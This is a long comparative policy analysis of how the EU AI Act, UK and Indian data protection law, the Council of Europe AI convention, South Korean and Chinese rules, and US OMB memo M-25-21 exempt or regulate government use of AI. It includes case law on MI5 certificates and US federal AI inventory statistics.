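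The case law also helps determine where national security ends. The Court described national security as the protection of the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. EU law defines public security in much the same terms, but public security is police work and stays inside the Act. The Court distinguishes the two by treating threats to national security as more serious and more specific than the general risk of crime and disorder.

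A judge can apply that test to a single surveillance order after the event, but a provider must decide which rules to follow while building the system, before anyone knows what threats it will be used against. The line is also getting harder to draw because police and intelligence agencies increasingly work together. Vogiatzoglou reported fears that governments would stretch the exclusion to cover border management, and cited the Pegasus spyware scandal as a precedent for overuse of the national security label. Until a case reaches the Court, the Commission and national authorities must enforce the boundary, and they may do so differently from country to country.

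Vogiatzoglou also gave a reason to expect less abuse. Few companies may find it profitable to develop a separate product for national security, so the exclusion might serve "more as a power play" than as a working rule. But this argument gives too little weight to Recital 24, under which suppliers don't need a separate product. They can sell one compliant product to everybody, and an intelligence agency can use it without being bound by the Act.

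### The governments' case

The best argument for the exclusion is that member states, rather than the EU, have authority over national security. They have never agreed to share control of their intelligence services, so an EU rule on national security would have lacked the consent on which EU law rests. National governments also have information about threats that an EU body does not.

Secrecy justifies special handling, but only the argument about competence explains a complete exclusion. High-risk systems bring duties to register, report serious incidents and give authorities access to documents, and an enemy could learn a good deal about an army's AI from such records. But the police have secrets too, and the Act protects them with a non-public register and safeguards for what it calls sensitive operational data. Lawmakers could have designed something similar for security agencies, with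 a security-cleared inspector in place of the ordinary authority.

Governments can also point out that other laws still apply. The laws of war require them to check whether a new weapon is legal before they adopt it. According to Verfassungsblog, the European Convention on Human Rights has no national security exclusion, and EU data protection law can still apply when an agency gets personal data from companies. These laws do limit governments, but people usually bring human rights claims after the harm, and only if they have learned that the state used AI on them. Weapons reviews are rarely public and do not cover software that only selects people for surveillance.

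### Police, border and welfare agencies

The Act still covers most state AI that affects individuals. The high-risk list in Annex III includes many systems for policing, migration and border control, and systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits. A public body that deploys a high-risk system must assign trained staff to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use.

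The Act would probably have covered only one of the systems behind the two benefits scandals. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. Robodebt applied a fixed rule that officials had written, so it would probably not have counted as AI. The Dutch tax authority's risk model learned from past applications and would very likely have been classed as high-risk. A provider can usually avoid that label by showing that a system does only preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people, as the Dutch model did.

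Even then, no outsider would have had to check the Dutch model before it was used. In the text from Osborne Clarke, providers of most Annex III systems, including those for welfare, policing and migration, assess their own compliance. A tax authority that builds its own model is the provider, so it certifies its own compliance. The main exception is biometric systems, which sometimes require an outside assessment. If a biometric system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, the public authority that supervises them carries out that assessment.

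For policing and migration, that supervisor must be the data protection authority or a body with the same legal guarantees of independence. The supervisor of welfare systems must also act impartially, but it does not have those guarantees, and the government has more freedom over where to put it and how to appoint its head.

The supervisor can also let an agency use a high-risk system before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security. In an emergency, the police can start using the system and request authorisation afterwards. If the supervisor refuses, the police must stop at once and discard the results. The supervisor must tell the Commission and the other member states about each authorisation, and they have 15 days to object. However, it does not have to share sensitive operational data with them, so they may have to decide whether to object without the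 most important details.

The 2026 amendments also require equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights to request an agency's AI Act documents from the supervisor, which obtains them from the agency if necessary. The EU regulation requires the supervisor to act without undue delay and preserves any power these bodies have under other laws to ask the agency directly. The extra step matters most where they have no such power, because they then depend on one public authority to get documents from another.

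### Live biometric identification

The Act bans the police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, of which the usual example is face recognition on street cameras. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and has three exceptions. Police may use the technology if it is strictly necessary:

- to find missing people, or victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
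- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack; or
- to find or identify a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, provided that the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Several conditions apply even then. The country must have passed a law that allows such use, so each government decides whether its own police may use the technology. The police can use it only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get permission from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an urgent case they can begin without permission if they request it within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and delete everything they collected.

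These conditions are strict by the standards of police law. The police must notify two authorities of each use, and the Commission publishes yearly totals. But the ban covers only law enforcement. An intelligence service that scans a station for a terrorist suspect for national security purposes does not need the permission that the Act requires of the police. Since the Court counts terrorism as a threat to national security, a government could in many cases choose whether the police or an intelligence service runs the cameras.

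Police face looser rules when they run face recognition on recorded footage. They need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, to search for a suspect or a convicted person, but not to first identify a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime. They may not search footage indiscriminately, without a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

### The part of the register that the public cannot see

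Public bodies must register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database. Anyone will be able to read the entry for a benefits system, which would give citizens in all 27 countries a public record that few governments now provide.

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go instead into a secure section of the register, which only the Commission and the national supervisors can read. Under Article 49(4), these entries leave out the description of the data a system uses and how it works, as well as the summary of the agency's fundamental rights assessment. The supervisor normally receives the results of that assessment separately, but a journalist or a defence lawyer cannot find out from the register that the system exists.

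A public list of every police tool could help criminals avoid detection, but that does not explain why the whole entry has to be secret. A smuggler would learn very little from the name of the agency and the general type of system, and outsiders could use that information to ask questions.

### Extra time for public authorities

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. Because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, the European Union moved the date for the Annex III list to 2 December 2027. Older systems have further transition periods:

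| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including the one on live biometric identification |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for new high-risk systems on the Annex III list |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Duties for AI in the EU's large border and police databases, if in use before 2 August 2027 |

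The EU AI Act's exemption for older high-risk systems favors private companies over public authorities, although the authorities' 2030 date looks like a privilege. A system that was on the market before the duties began is exempt as long as nobody changes its design significantly. This exemption has no end date for private users, but public authorities lose it in August 2030.

Even so, an agency has a reason to buy early. An agency that puts a benefits model into service on 1 December 2027 has 32 months to comply, but one that installs a new type of system two days later must comply at once. According to the amending regulation, the grace period applies to the type and model of a system, not to each copy, so another agency could install the same unchanged product in 2028 and still have until August 2030.

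The last date in the table, 31 December 2030, is the deadline for AI in databases such as the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards across Europe use to search for people and stolen objects. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the consolidated text, confirms the date. These databases hold records on millions of people, many of them foreigners who cannot vote in the EU. They have the longest transition, though the bans apply to them in the meantime.

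### Whether a state fines its own bodies

A company that breaks the Act's bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches the limits are €15 million and 3%. Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far such fines can apply to its own public authorities. The 2026 amendments changed other parts of Article 99 but not this one. The EU's own institutions can also be fined, but by no more than €1.5 million.

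A government can decide that its police and welfare agencies will never pay a fine under the Act. One defensible reason is that fines deter a ministry less than a company, as in the Dutch benefits scandal. A supervisor can also order an agency to correct a system or stop using it, which may matter more to officials than a fine. But the Dutch fines brought front-page coverage of an official finding of illegality, and a regulator that cannot fine a ministry has one less way to make the ministry take it seriously.

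### From commercial model to defence ministry

Article 2(3) excludes certain AI *systems*, but the Act's main duties on frontier AI apply to *models*. A model is the trained software at the core of a system. The system also includes what people need to use the model, such as a screen to type into and a connection to their files.

A company that trains a general-purpose model using 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will pass 10²⁵, the level above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. When the company puts the model on sale in the EU, it must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Because of the presumed systemic risk, it must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents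 and protect the model against theft. The EU AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these duties.

A defence ministry then buys the ordinary commercial version and uses it to summarise intelligence reports. The ministry has no duties under the Act, because this use is exclusively for defence. The company keeps all its duties for the model, which is still on general sale. One of these is to report what it knows about any serious incident the model causes. This is harder when the incident happens inside the ministry, which does not have to tell the company anything.

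The ministry then hires a contractor to adapt the model for planning cyberattacks. The contractor trains it further on classified material and removes the safeguards that make it refuse such work. The finished system is outside the Act, so the contractor does not have to assess, document or register it. The original company safety-tested the commercial version with its safeguards in place, and the Act does not require anyone to test the version without them.

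The contractor's duties for the adapted model depend on how much computing power it used to adapt it. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. If the contractor used 10²³ operations, that is one two-hundredth of the threshold, and it has no model duties.

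The Act is less clear about a large new model that a company trains for the ministry and sells to nobody else. Article 2(3) mentions only systems, while the exclusions in the same article for scientific research and for testing before release mention both systems and models, as the text from Osborne Clarke shows. On a literal reading, lawmakers could have excluded models for defence too but did not, so the company would owe the full set of frontier duties. A government would answer that the Act must not affect its powers over national security, whatever type of entity it has entrusted with the work. Both readings are reasonable. The question would hardly arise if the ministry trained the model itself and never supplied it commercially, because the model duties begin when a model goes on the market.

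Finally, suppose the ministry lends the contractor's system to the police, who use it to profile suspects in criminal investigations. This use is high-risk, and the exclusion no longer applies. The police have changed the system's purpose, so they become its provider as well as its deployer. Once the high-risk duties apply, they must manage its risks, document it, assess its compliance and enter it in the non-public part of the register. They will need to know how the contractor trained the system and what it removed. The Act requires an earlier provider to give a new one such information, but this contractor sold the system outside the Act and could argue that it has no duty to help the police.

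## What do data protection laws, treaties and other countries' AI laws exempt?

A system that scores benefit claims or matches faces processes personal data, so data protection law can apply to it even if its software is too simple to count as AI. Data protection law restricts a model that looks for software flaws much less, because such a model may handle no personal data.

Exemptions for the state are easiest to compare by asking which bodies or activities are exempt, which duties they are exempt from, who decides, and who can review the decision.

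| Law | Who or what is exempt | From which duties | Who decides | Who can review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Activities outside EU law, such as a state's own national security work | All | Each government, within limits set by the EU treaties | National courts and the EU Court of Justice |
| EU police data directive | Police, when openness would harm their work | Mainly duties to inform people and show them their data | The police, on grounds set by national law | Data protection authority and courts |
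| UK Data Protection Act 2018, police rules | Police data, where national security requires it | Most data principles, all individual rights, many of the regulator's powers | The police force, with or without a minister's certificate | Regulator and courts, and a tribunal for certificates |
| India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, section 17(2)(a) | Any state body the central government names | All | The central government | Constitutional courts |
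| Council of Europe AI convention | National security activities and defence | All | Each state | No international court under the convention |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI solely for defence or national security, as specified by decree | All | The executive, by presidential decree | Courts |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | State bodies, where notice would impede their duties | The duty to notify people | The state body | A higher state body or the data regulator |

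The most important difference is whether an agency must justify an exemption case by case or the executive can simply grant it. When an agency has to justify an exemption, somebody else can check its reasons. British police have to do this, at least on paper, but Indian agencies don't once their government has exempted them.

### The EU's data laws

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) binds public bodies as well as companies. Benefits agencies have no general exemption, which is why the Dutch regulator could fine the tax authority over its childcare benefits model. Under Article 23(1), quoted in an opinion on BAILII, a free database of judgments, governments can restrict people's GDPR rights only through legislation. The restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. National security is one of the permitted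 grounds.

National security is also the standard example of an activity entirely outside the GDPR, according to DSGVO-Portal's *GDPR Recital 16*. The official reason is that national security falls outside EU law. Governments make the same argument about the EU's competence to justify Article 2(3) of the AI Act.

A law can both exclude national security and list it as a ground for restricting rights because, under the Court of Justice's telecoms rulings, the exclusion covers intelligence services acting alone but not the telecoms companies that supply them with data. A government that wants a telecoms company to hand over data must therefore meet the necessity test. If an intelligence service then analyses the data with its own AI, only national law and human rights law apply. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2025) found the boundary "unclear and convoluted", and it is especially hard to draw when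 a private firm such as Palantir supplies the predictive software.

The GDPR also exempts the work of police and prosecutors on criminal offences, as DSGVO-Portal's *GDPR Chapter 1* shows. A separate directive, 2016/680, covers this work. Police may refuse to show people their data only as far and for as long as this is necessary and proportionate, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation. Refusals are allowed because a suspect who could read the file might destroy evidence or threaten a witness. Anyone the police refuse can ask the data protection authority to check the data on their behalf. Each member state writes its own law to carry out the directive, so the details vary.

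### The UK's necessity test

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR but extended it, in *Article 2 Material scope*, to activities that used to fall outside EU law. British data law therefore covers national security work, and a public body needs an exemption to avoid a particular duty. Ordinary public bodies, police forces and intelligence services each follow a separate set of rules with its own national security exemption. The exemption for ordinary public bodies also covers defence.

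Until September 2025, police could rely on national security only to withhold certain information from people, such as whether the force held data on them or had lost it in a breach. Section 88 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced those limited restrictions with a much broader exemption. Where national security requires it, police can now set aside:

- most of the data protection principles, including the rule that data must be accurate;
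- all the rights of individuals, including safeguards against automated decisions;
- the duty to report data breaches to the regulator and the people affected; and
- the regulator's powers to demand information, enter and inspect premises, and order a force to comply.

Processing must still be lawful, and the extra conditions for sensitive data, such as biometric data that identifies a person, still apply. The police also keep their general duties of accountability and security.

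The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interprets "required" as reasonably necessary in its guidance, *National security exemption* (2025). A force must show a real possibility that complying with a specific duty would harm national security, though the harm need not be direct or immediate. It cannot use the exemption to avoid embarrassment, or simply because the data serves a national security purpose. The force must record that it used the exemption and why, and the ICO may ask for its reasons.

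The ICO gives the example of a suspect in a secret counter-terrorism investigation who asks the police for his data. The force weighs his rights against the risk of tipping him off, refuses, and records its reasons. It tells him in general terms that he can complain to the ICO or go to court. When he asks again after the investigation has closed, the force has to reconsider, but it may still refuse in order to protect its sources.

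The police apply the test themselves, which weakens it. They may also adopt a general policy of neither confirming nor denying that they hold data on someone, as long as they consider whether special circumstances call for a different answer. A person who gets such a reply may not know there is anything to challenge. Still, the written record gives the ICO or a judge something to examine later, which Robodebt's overseers often lacked.

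The UK government's *National Security Data Protection and Investigatory Powers Framework* defends the system as a whole as providing "unprecedented independent oversight". That oversight comes from bodies outside data protection law as well as from the ICO.

### Ministerial certificates

A minister can make an exemption much harder to challenge by signing a certificate. Under section 79 (*National security*) of the Data Protection Act 2018, a certificate signed by a cabinet minister, the Attorney General or the Advocate General for Scotland is "conclusive evidence" that national security requires the exemption. The certificate can describe the data in general terms and apply to data that the police have not yet collected.

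Police do not need a certificate to use the exemption. According to the ICO, a certificate is meant to give greater legal certainty. The ICO publishes the details of every certificate, although it may have to leave out the text and give only the date and the minister's name. Intelligence services and ordinary public bodies can have certificates too. When Parliament was considering the 2018 law, a House of Lords committee noted in UK Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* that ordinary public bodies could have them for national security but not for defence.

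Anyone directly affected by a minister's national security certificate can appeal to a tribunal. The tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, which British courts use to check the legality of official decisions. It can quash the certificate if the minister lacked reasonable grounds for issuing it, but it does not decide for itself whether national security requires the exemption.

### Norman Baker's case against MI5

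On 12 July 2000 Norman Baker, a member of Parliament who had campaigned on environmental issues, asked MI5, Britain's domestic security service, for any data it held on him. Ten days later Jack Straw, the Home Secretary, signed a certificate under an older Data Protection Act, whose wording on certificates was almost the same. The certificate exempted any personal data that MI5 processed in carrying out its statutory functions. Baker had meanwhile received an anonymous letter, supposedly from someone at MI5, alleging that the service had a file on him. MI5 told him it had nothing on him in its staff, building security or commercial records, and would neither confirm nor deny holding any other data.

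Baker appealed, with the support of the Information Commissioner. The decision, *Norman Baker MP v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2001), was the tribunal's first in such a case. Baker accepted that MI5 could refuse to confirm or deny when an answer would harm national security. He objected that the certificate let MI5 refuse even when an answer would be harmless.

The tribunal agreed with him and quashed the certificate on 1 October 2001. Both sides accepted that MI5 held some data it could safely release, and the government had produced no evidence that considering each request would be unduly burdensome. Since 1989, MI5's functions had also included work that did not necessarily concern national security. The panel gave little weight to the government's argument that people could complain instead to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about the intelligence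 services.

The tribunal thought the certificate's basic defect was that it based the exemption on why MI5 held the data, when it should have based it on how releasing the data, or admitting to having it, would affect national security. The EU AI Act's exclusion also depends on a system's purpose, so an agency does not have to show that complying with the Act would cause harm.

Baker's victory changed MI5's procedure more than its power to decide. David Blunkett, the next Home Secretary, told Parliament that he had signed a new certificate on 10 December to take account of the ruling (Hansard's *HC Deb 19 December 2001 vol 377 cc491-2W* (2001)). The new certificate required MI5 to examine each request on its merits. Baker received some data in April 2002, according to a later ruling collected by GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight. MI5 still refused to say whether it had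 more.

Tony Gosling, a trade union official in Bristol, then challenged the new certificate because it left MI5 as the sole judge of each request. In *Tony Gosling v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the tribunal saw merit in his argument. It had no reason to think that MI5 was acting unlawfully, but thought it would be "naïve" to rule out that the service might withhold data because the data raised questions about its own activities. The tribunal seriously doubted that Parliament had meant MI5 to decide without any independent scrutiny. But it concluded that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal could hear complaints about such refusals and was best placed to do so.

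### Whether the regulator can check an exemption

Baker could appeal because MI5 sent him the certificate. In a later case, a man asked the immigration department for his data and did not know that the department had relied on national security to withhold some of it. He complained to the Information Commissioner, who demanded to see the missing passages. Blunkett responded in March 2004 with a certificate that exempted the passages from the Commissioner's powers.

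The tribunal quashed this certificate too, and in 2006 the High Court upheld its decision in *Secretary of State for Home Department v The Information Tribunal*. Government lawyers had argued that only the person who asked for the data could appeal, and that the Commissioner had no authority to assess national security claims. The court held that the Commissioner could check whether a department had properly claimed an exemption, and could appeal against a certificate that obstructed this check. The government could still issue a new certificate if showing the passages to the Commissioner would itself endanger national security.

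The ruling matters because a regulator can challenge an exemption that the person affected does not know about. It may be harder to rely on for police data today. The court based its decision largely on a general duty of the Commissioner that the exemption did not then cover, and on an EU directive that no longer applies. The 2025 Act lets police set aside some of the Commissioner's general functions.

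Ministers sometimes back down before a tribunal can rule. In two later appeals, by Fryers and Hogg, the government proposed to withdraw the certificates after a review and to file no more substantive evidence, according to a case document published by the UK government. This may have helped the appellants, but it left the underlying legal questions unanswered.

### Joint work by police and intelligence services

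The 2025 Act also lets the Home Secretary move some police work under the data rules for intelligence services. A police force and at least one intelligence service apply for a designation notice, which allows them to control data jointly. The Home Secretary can grant the notice only if they consider it necessary to safeguard national security.

The minister justified the change by saying that separate rules for police and intelligence services prevented joint control and made cooperation harder (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 9th September 2025*, 2025). He presented it as a return to the position under the 1998 Act (Hansard, 2025). In the Lords, the government added that a notice covers only the processing described in the application and that the Home Secretary must consult the ICO first (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 17th September 2025*, 2025).

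The ICO can object when consulted but cannot veto the decision. The Home Secretary, who makes the decision, is also responsible for MI5 and for policing in England and Wales, and so has a stake in the joint work going ahead.

### India's power to exempt its own agencies

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act (India Code, 2023) can exempt a police or security agency in two main ways. One is section 17(1), which covers specific purposes, such as preventing or investigating crime. It removes most of the agency's duties, but the agency is still responsible for complying with the rest and for taking reasonable steps to keep data secure.

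Section 17(2)(a) goes much further. The central government can name any "instrumentality of the State", and the Act then does not apply to data that the body processes in the interests of India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries, public order or preventing incitement to certain related offences. If the body passes the data to the central government, the government's processing of it is also exempt.

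These interests are the official justification, and most of them are also grounds for restricting free speech under Article 19(2) of India's constitution. But the constitution allows only "reasonable" restrictions, and section 17(2)(a) has no equivalent word. It also doesn't require the exemption to be necessary, although the next clause requires this for research and statistics. In *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026), the law firm ELP pointed out that the government need not limit an exemption to particular types of data, set an end date or attach any safeguards.

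Suppose a police database of face scans leaks because nobody set a password:

- Under British law, the force is still responsible for the poor security. It can keep the leak from the regulator and the people affected only if national security requires it.
- Under section 17(1) of the Indian Act, the force does not have to report the leak, but it has broken its duty to keep data secure. Someone in the database who finds out can complain to the Data Protection Board.
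- If the Indian government has named the force under section 17(2)(a) and the data falls within the exemption, the force has broken no duty under the Act. As ELP noted, the Board cannot hear a complaint.

A person could still go to India's higher courts, because in 2017 the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right and required the state to justify interfering with it. That route is slower and more expensive than a complaint to a regulator. The person would also have to learn about the leak first, and the Act would not require anyone to tell them.

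The Board's independence is limited. The central government appoints the Board's members for two-year terms and can reappoint them, so a member who wants another term has a reason to avoid offending the government. The Board also needs the government's approval to appoint staff. The Act does protect members' pay during their term and gives them a hearing before the government can remove them.

Other exemptions can cover bodies the government has not named. State bodies do not have to erase personal data when they no longer need it. For the first five years after the Act comes into force, the government can also exempt any organisation from any provision, but it must state how long this exemption will last.

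India's courts may still narrow the Act. In October 2026 the Supreme Court asked the government to respond to a new challenge and scheduled it to be heard on 17 November with other pending challenges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026). The new case concerns press freedom, so it may not settle whether the state can exempt its own agencies.

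### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The EU, the UK and the United States were among those that signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Signing does not bind a state to carry out the treaty. The treaty enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

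The convention is mainly about the state. Governments that join must apply it to public authorities and to private companies acting for them, but have more freedom in how they deal with the rest of the private sector. Adams and colleagues found the reverse in national policies, which mostly treat AI as something to regulate in the market.

However, Article 3(2) does not require a state to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. The exemption comes with an understanding that these activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. A state can decide for itself that an activity concerns national security, but the exemption does not release it from its other obligations. People in Council of Europe countries can still take a human rights claim to the European Court of Human Rights, but countries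 outside the organisation, such as the United States, are not subject to that court.

Article 3(4) excludes national defence completely, without any such understanding. The official reason is that the organisation's 1949 founding statute puts national defence outside its remit.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, exempts AI that is developed and used solely for national defence or national security, if a presidential decree specifies it. "Solely" limits the exemption much as "exclusively" does in the EU AI Act. The decree requirement could make the Korean exemption narrower and clearer, because a ministry cannot exempt a system just by describing it as a defence or security system. But the executive writes the decree, so it can also widen the exemption without the legislature's approval.

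The Act can cover most other AI used by the Korean state. Its list of high-impact uses includes biometric analysis for criminal investigations and decisions about who qualifies for public services. The Ministry of Science and ICT both enforces the Act and promotes the country's AI industry.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public within the country. Providers must follow rules on content, training data and security assessment. The measures exempt any organisation, whether a government agency or a company, that uses a model only for its own work. Their official aim is to balance development with security, and the exemption lets organisations adopt AI internally without following rules meant for services offered to the public.

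China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies to state bodies. They may process personal data only within their legal powers and only as far as their duties require. They must also notify the people concerned, unless the law requires confidentiality or notice would impede their duties. The justification for this exception resembles the one for police secrecy in Europe, but the exception covers every state body and every duty, including routine administration.

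The main weakness of China's necessity test is that it depends on officials who answer to the same party leadership as the agencies they check. If a state body breaks the law, either a higher state body or the authority responsible for data protection can order it to correct the problem, and officials may face disciplinary action. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the lead data regulator, also leads enforcement of the generative AI measures and shares its leadership with a Communist Party office.

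## What rules does the US government set for its own AI?

Most rules on how US federal agencies use AI come from executive branch directives. Congress has required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, to issue guidance on the subject. It has also required most agencies to list their AI uses every year. But the president's appointees decide what the guidance contains, and they can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A president can also revoke Executive Order 14409, which covers frontier models.

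The main directive for civilian work is a memorandum known as M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued it in April 2025 to replace a roughly year-old Biden administration memo. Much of the older system survived, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Agencies still had to test risky systems, assess their impact and monitor them, and they could still get waivers. The new memo merged the categories "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one, "high-impact AI".

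M-25-21 binds agencies but gives the public no rights. Someone who loses a benefit after an agency skips a required test would have to sue under another law, such as one against discrimination.

### Which uses count as high-impact

A use of AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, a person's civil rights, access to public services, health or safety. The memo lists 15 kinds of use that are presumed to meet this test, including identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by visa and asylum applicants, deciding who stays eligible for benefits, and detecting benefit fraud.

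M-25-21 does not count software as AI if it only follows rules people have written, so it would not have covered Robodebt. The EU AI Act probably would not have covered Robodebt either. M-25-21 would have covered the Dutch tax authority's risk model.

An agency can rebut the presumption by having one of its officials notify its Chief AI Officer in writing that a use does not meet the definition, and by publishing a summary. OMB sees the full reasoning only if it asks.

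The usual reason is that the AI is not a "principal basis" for the decision, a phrase the memo does not define. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, pointed out that AI usually informs a human decision, so it is hard to tell how much the decision depends on it. She thought it would be easier to ask whether AI was part of the process at all. Her test would be clearer but would also cover many trivial uses, such as software that puts case files in date order.

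Hiring shows how much room the rules leave for interpretation. Pre-employment screening is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Yet in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM was interpreting a rule that restrains AI in hiring while also wanting more AI used there.

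### What agencies must do, and who can excuse them

For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment, in conditions close to real ones;
- write an impact assessment, which covers the data, the expected benefit and the effects on privacy and civil rights;
- monitor the system for errors and harm;
- train the staff who operate it;
- keep suitable human oversight;
- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate; and
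- let users and the public comment, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they did all this, and had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply.

Pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them and they are of "limited scale and duration", which the memo does not quantify. The officer can also waive any of the practices for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, review it every year and publish a summary.

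The first ground for a waiver protects the public, and the second protects the agency's work. The officer who weighs them must also promote AI in the agency. A White House fact sheet, quoted by MeriTalk, described the officers' new role as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". These officers are the kind of agent Biber described, with one goal that is easy to count (systems adopted) and another that is hard to count (harm avoided).

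### A benefits model under these rules

If a US benefits agency wanted a model like the Dutch one, which scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, the model would be classified as high-impact by default. Fraud detection is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

The manager who wants the model could argue that staff decide every claim on the evidence and use the score only to choose which claims to check. This argument is weak if a high score can delay a payment, because the score is then the main reason for an action that harms the claimant. But the Chief AI Officer could accept the argument without any outsider's agreement. Under the EU AI Act, the agency could not use this argument to avoid the high-risk label, because the model profiles people.

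If the model keeps its label, the agency tests it and writes the impact assessment, which must describe any data on groups that discrimination law protects. That data would probably include a field for second nationality, so the agency would at least have a record of the feature that the Dutch regulator later condemned.

A reviewer who did not help develop the model then looks for gaps in the assessment. This reviewer works for the same agency, and an official can accept the risk despite the reviewer's objections. The memo encourages agencies to give that decision to the official responsible for the programme's results. That official knows the work and will get the blame if the model fails, but may also have promised savings from it, as the departments behind Robodebt had.

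| Decision | Who makes it | What the agency must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model is not high-impact | Agency official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer | A public summary, and the reasoning if OMB asks |
| The model is only a pilot | Chief AI Officer | No separate public notice |
| The assessment has no serious gaps | Reviewer inside the agency | No duty to publish the review |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Agency official | No duty to publish the decision |
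| A required practice can be waived | Chief AI Officer | A report to OMB and a public summary |

The agency makes every decision in the table. OMB can ask questions afterwards, but it also tells agencies to adopt AI faster, so it is an imperfect check on those that do. A claimant's best protection is probably the right to appeal, which under other laws can bring the case before a judge.

### What the inventories show

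Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the rise from 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69%. GovExec used a 2024 total of 1,757, probably an early count that left out several agencies. Better reporting also explains some of the growth. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects.

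Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 uses, or 12%, as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2024, under the older categories, the figure was 351 uses, or 16.5%.

Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although the memo presumes that they are. They therefore rebutted the presumption in at least about one case in five, a minimum that assumes all 445 high-impact uses were also on the presumed list. Some of these decisions were surely right. NASA, for instance, assessed three uses it had first flagged and found that they did not meet the criteria.

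Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years, which gives a better idea of how the change of memo affected classification. Of those that carried a rights or safety label in 2024, 175 were still high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Another eight had no such label in 2024 but were high-impact in 2025. Nine of the 32 downgraded uses were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help FBI field offices sort through threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies therefore still treated most of the labeled uses as high-impact, but some of those they downgraded could lead to a criminal investigation.

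Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required information on how they were managing risk for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses. An agency may have tested a system without reporting it. Friedler noted that Veterans Affairs had published more about its safeguards in 2024 and might still have them, but said the missing information made her less confident.

As the April 2026 deadline passed, Veterans Affairs and several other agencies told reporters they had complied. Others reclassified some of their uses, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline, according to FedScoop's *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*. FedScoop later reported that the Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement, posted its updated inventory months after the deadline. An agency that removes a high-impact label just before a deadline may have looked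 at the system more carefully or found an easier way to comply.

OMB collects information on waivers under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), but FedScoop's analysis of the 2025 inventory gives no total. Under the older memo, OMB granted one-year extensions for 206 uses in 2024, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. Agencies had cited trouble with independent evaluations and impact assessments, among other things. M-25-21 has no such extensions, so an agency that is not ready must stop using the system, get a waiver from its own Chief AI Officer, or decide that the use is not high-impact.

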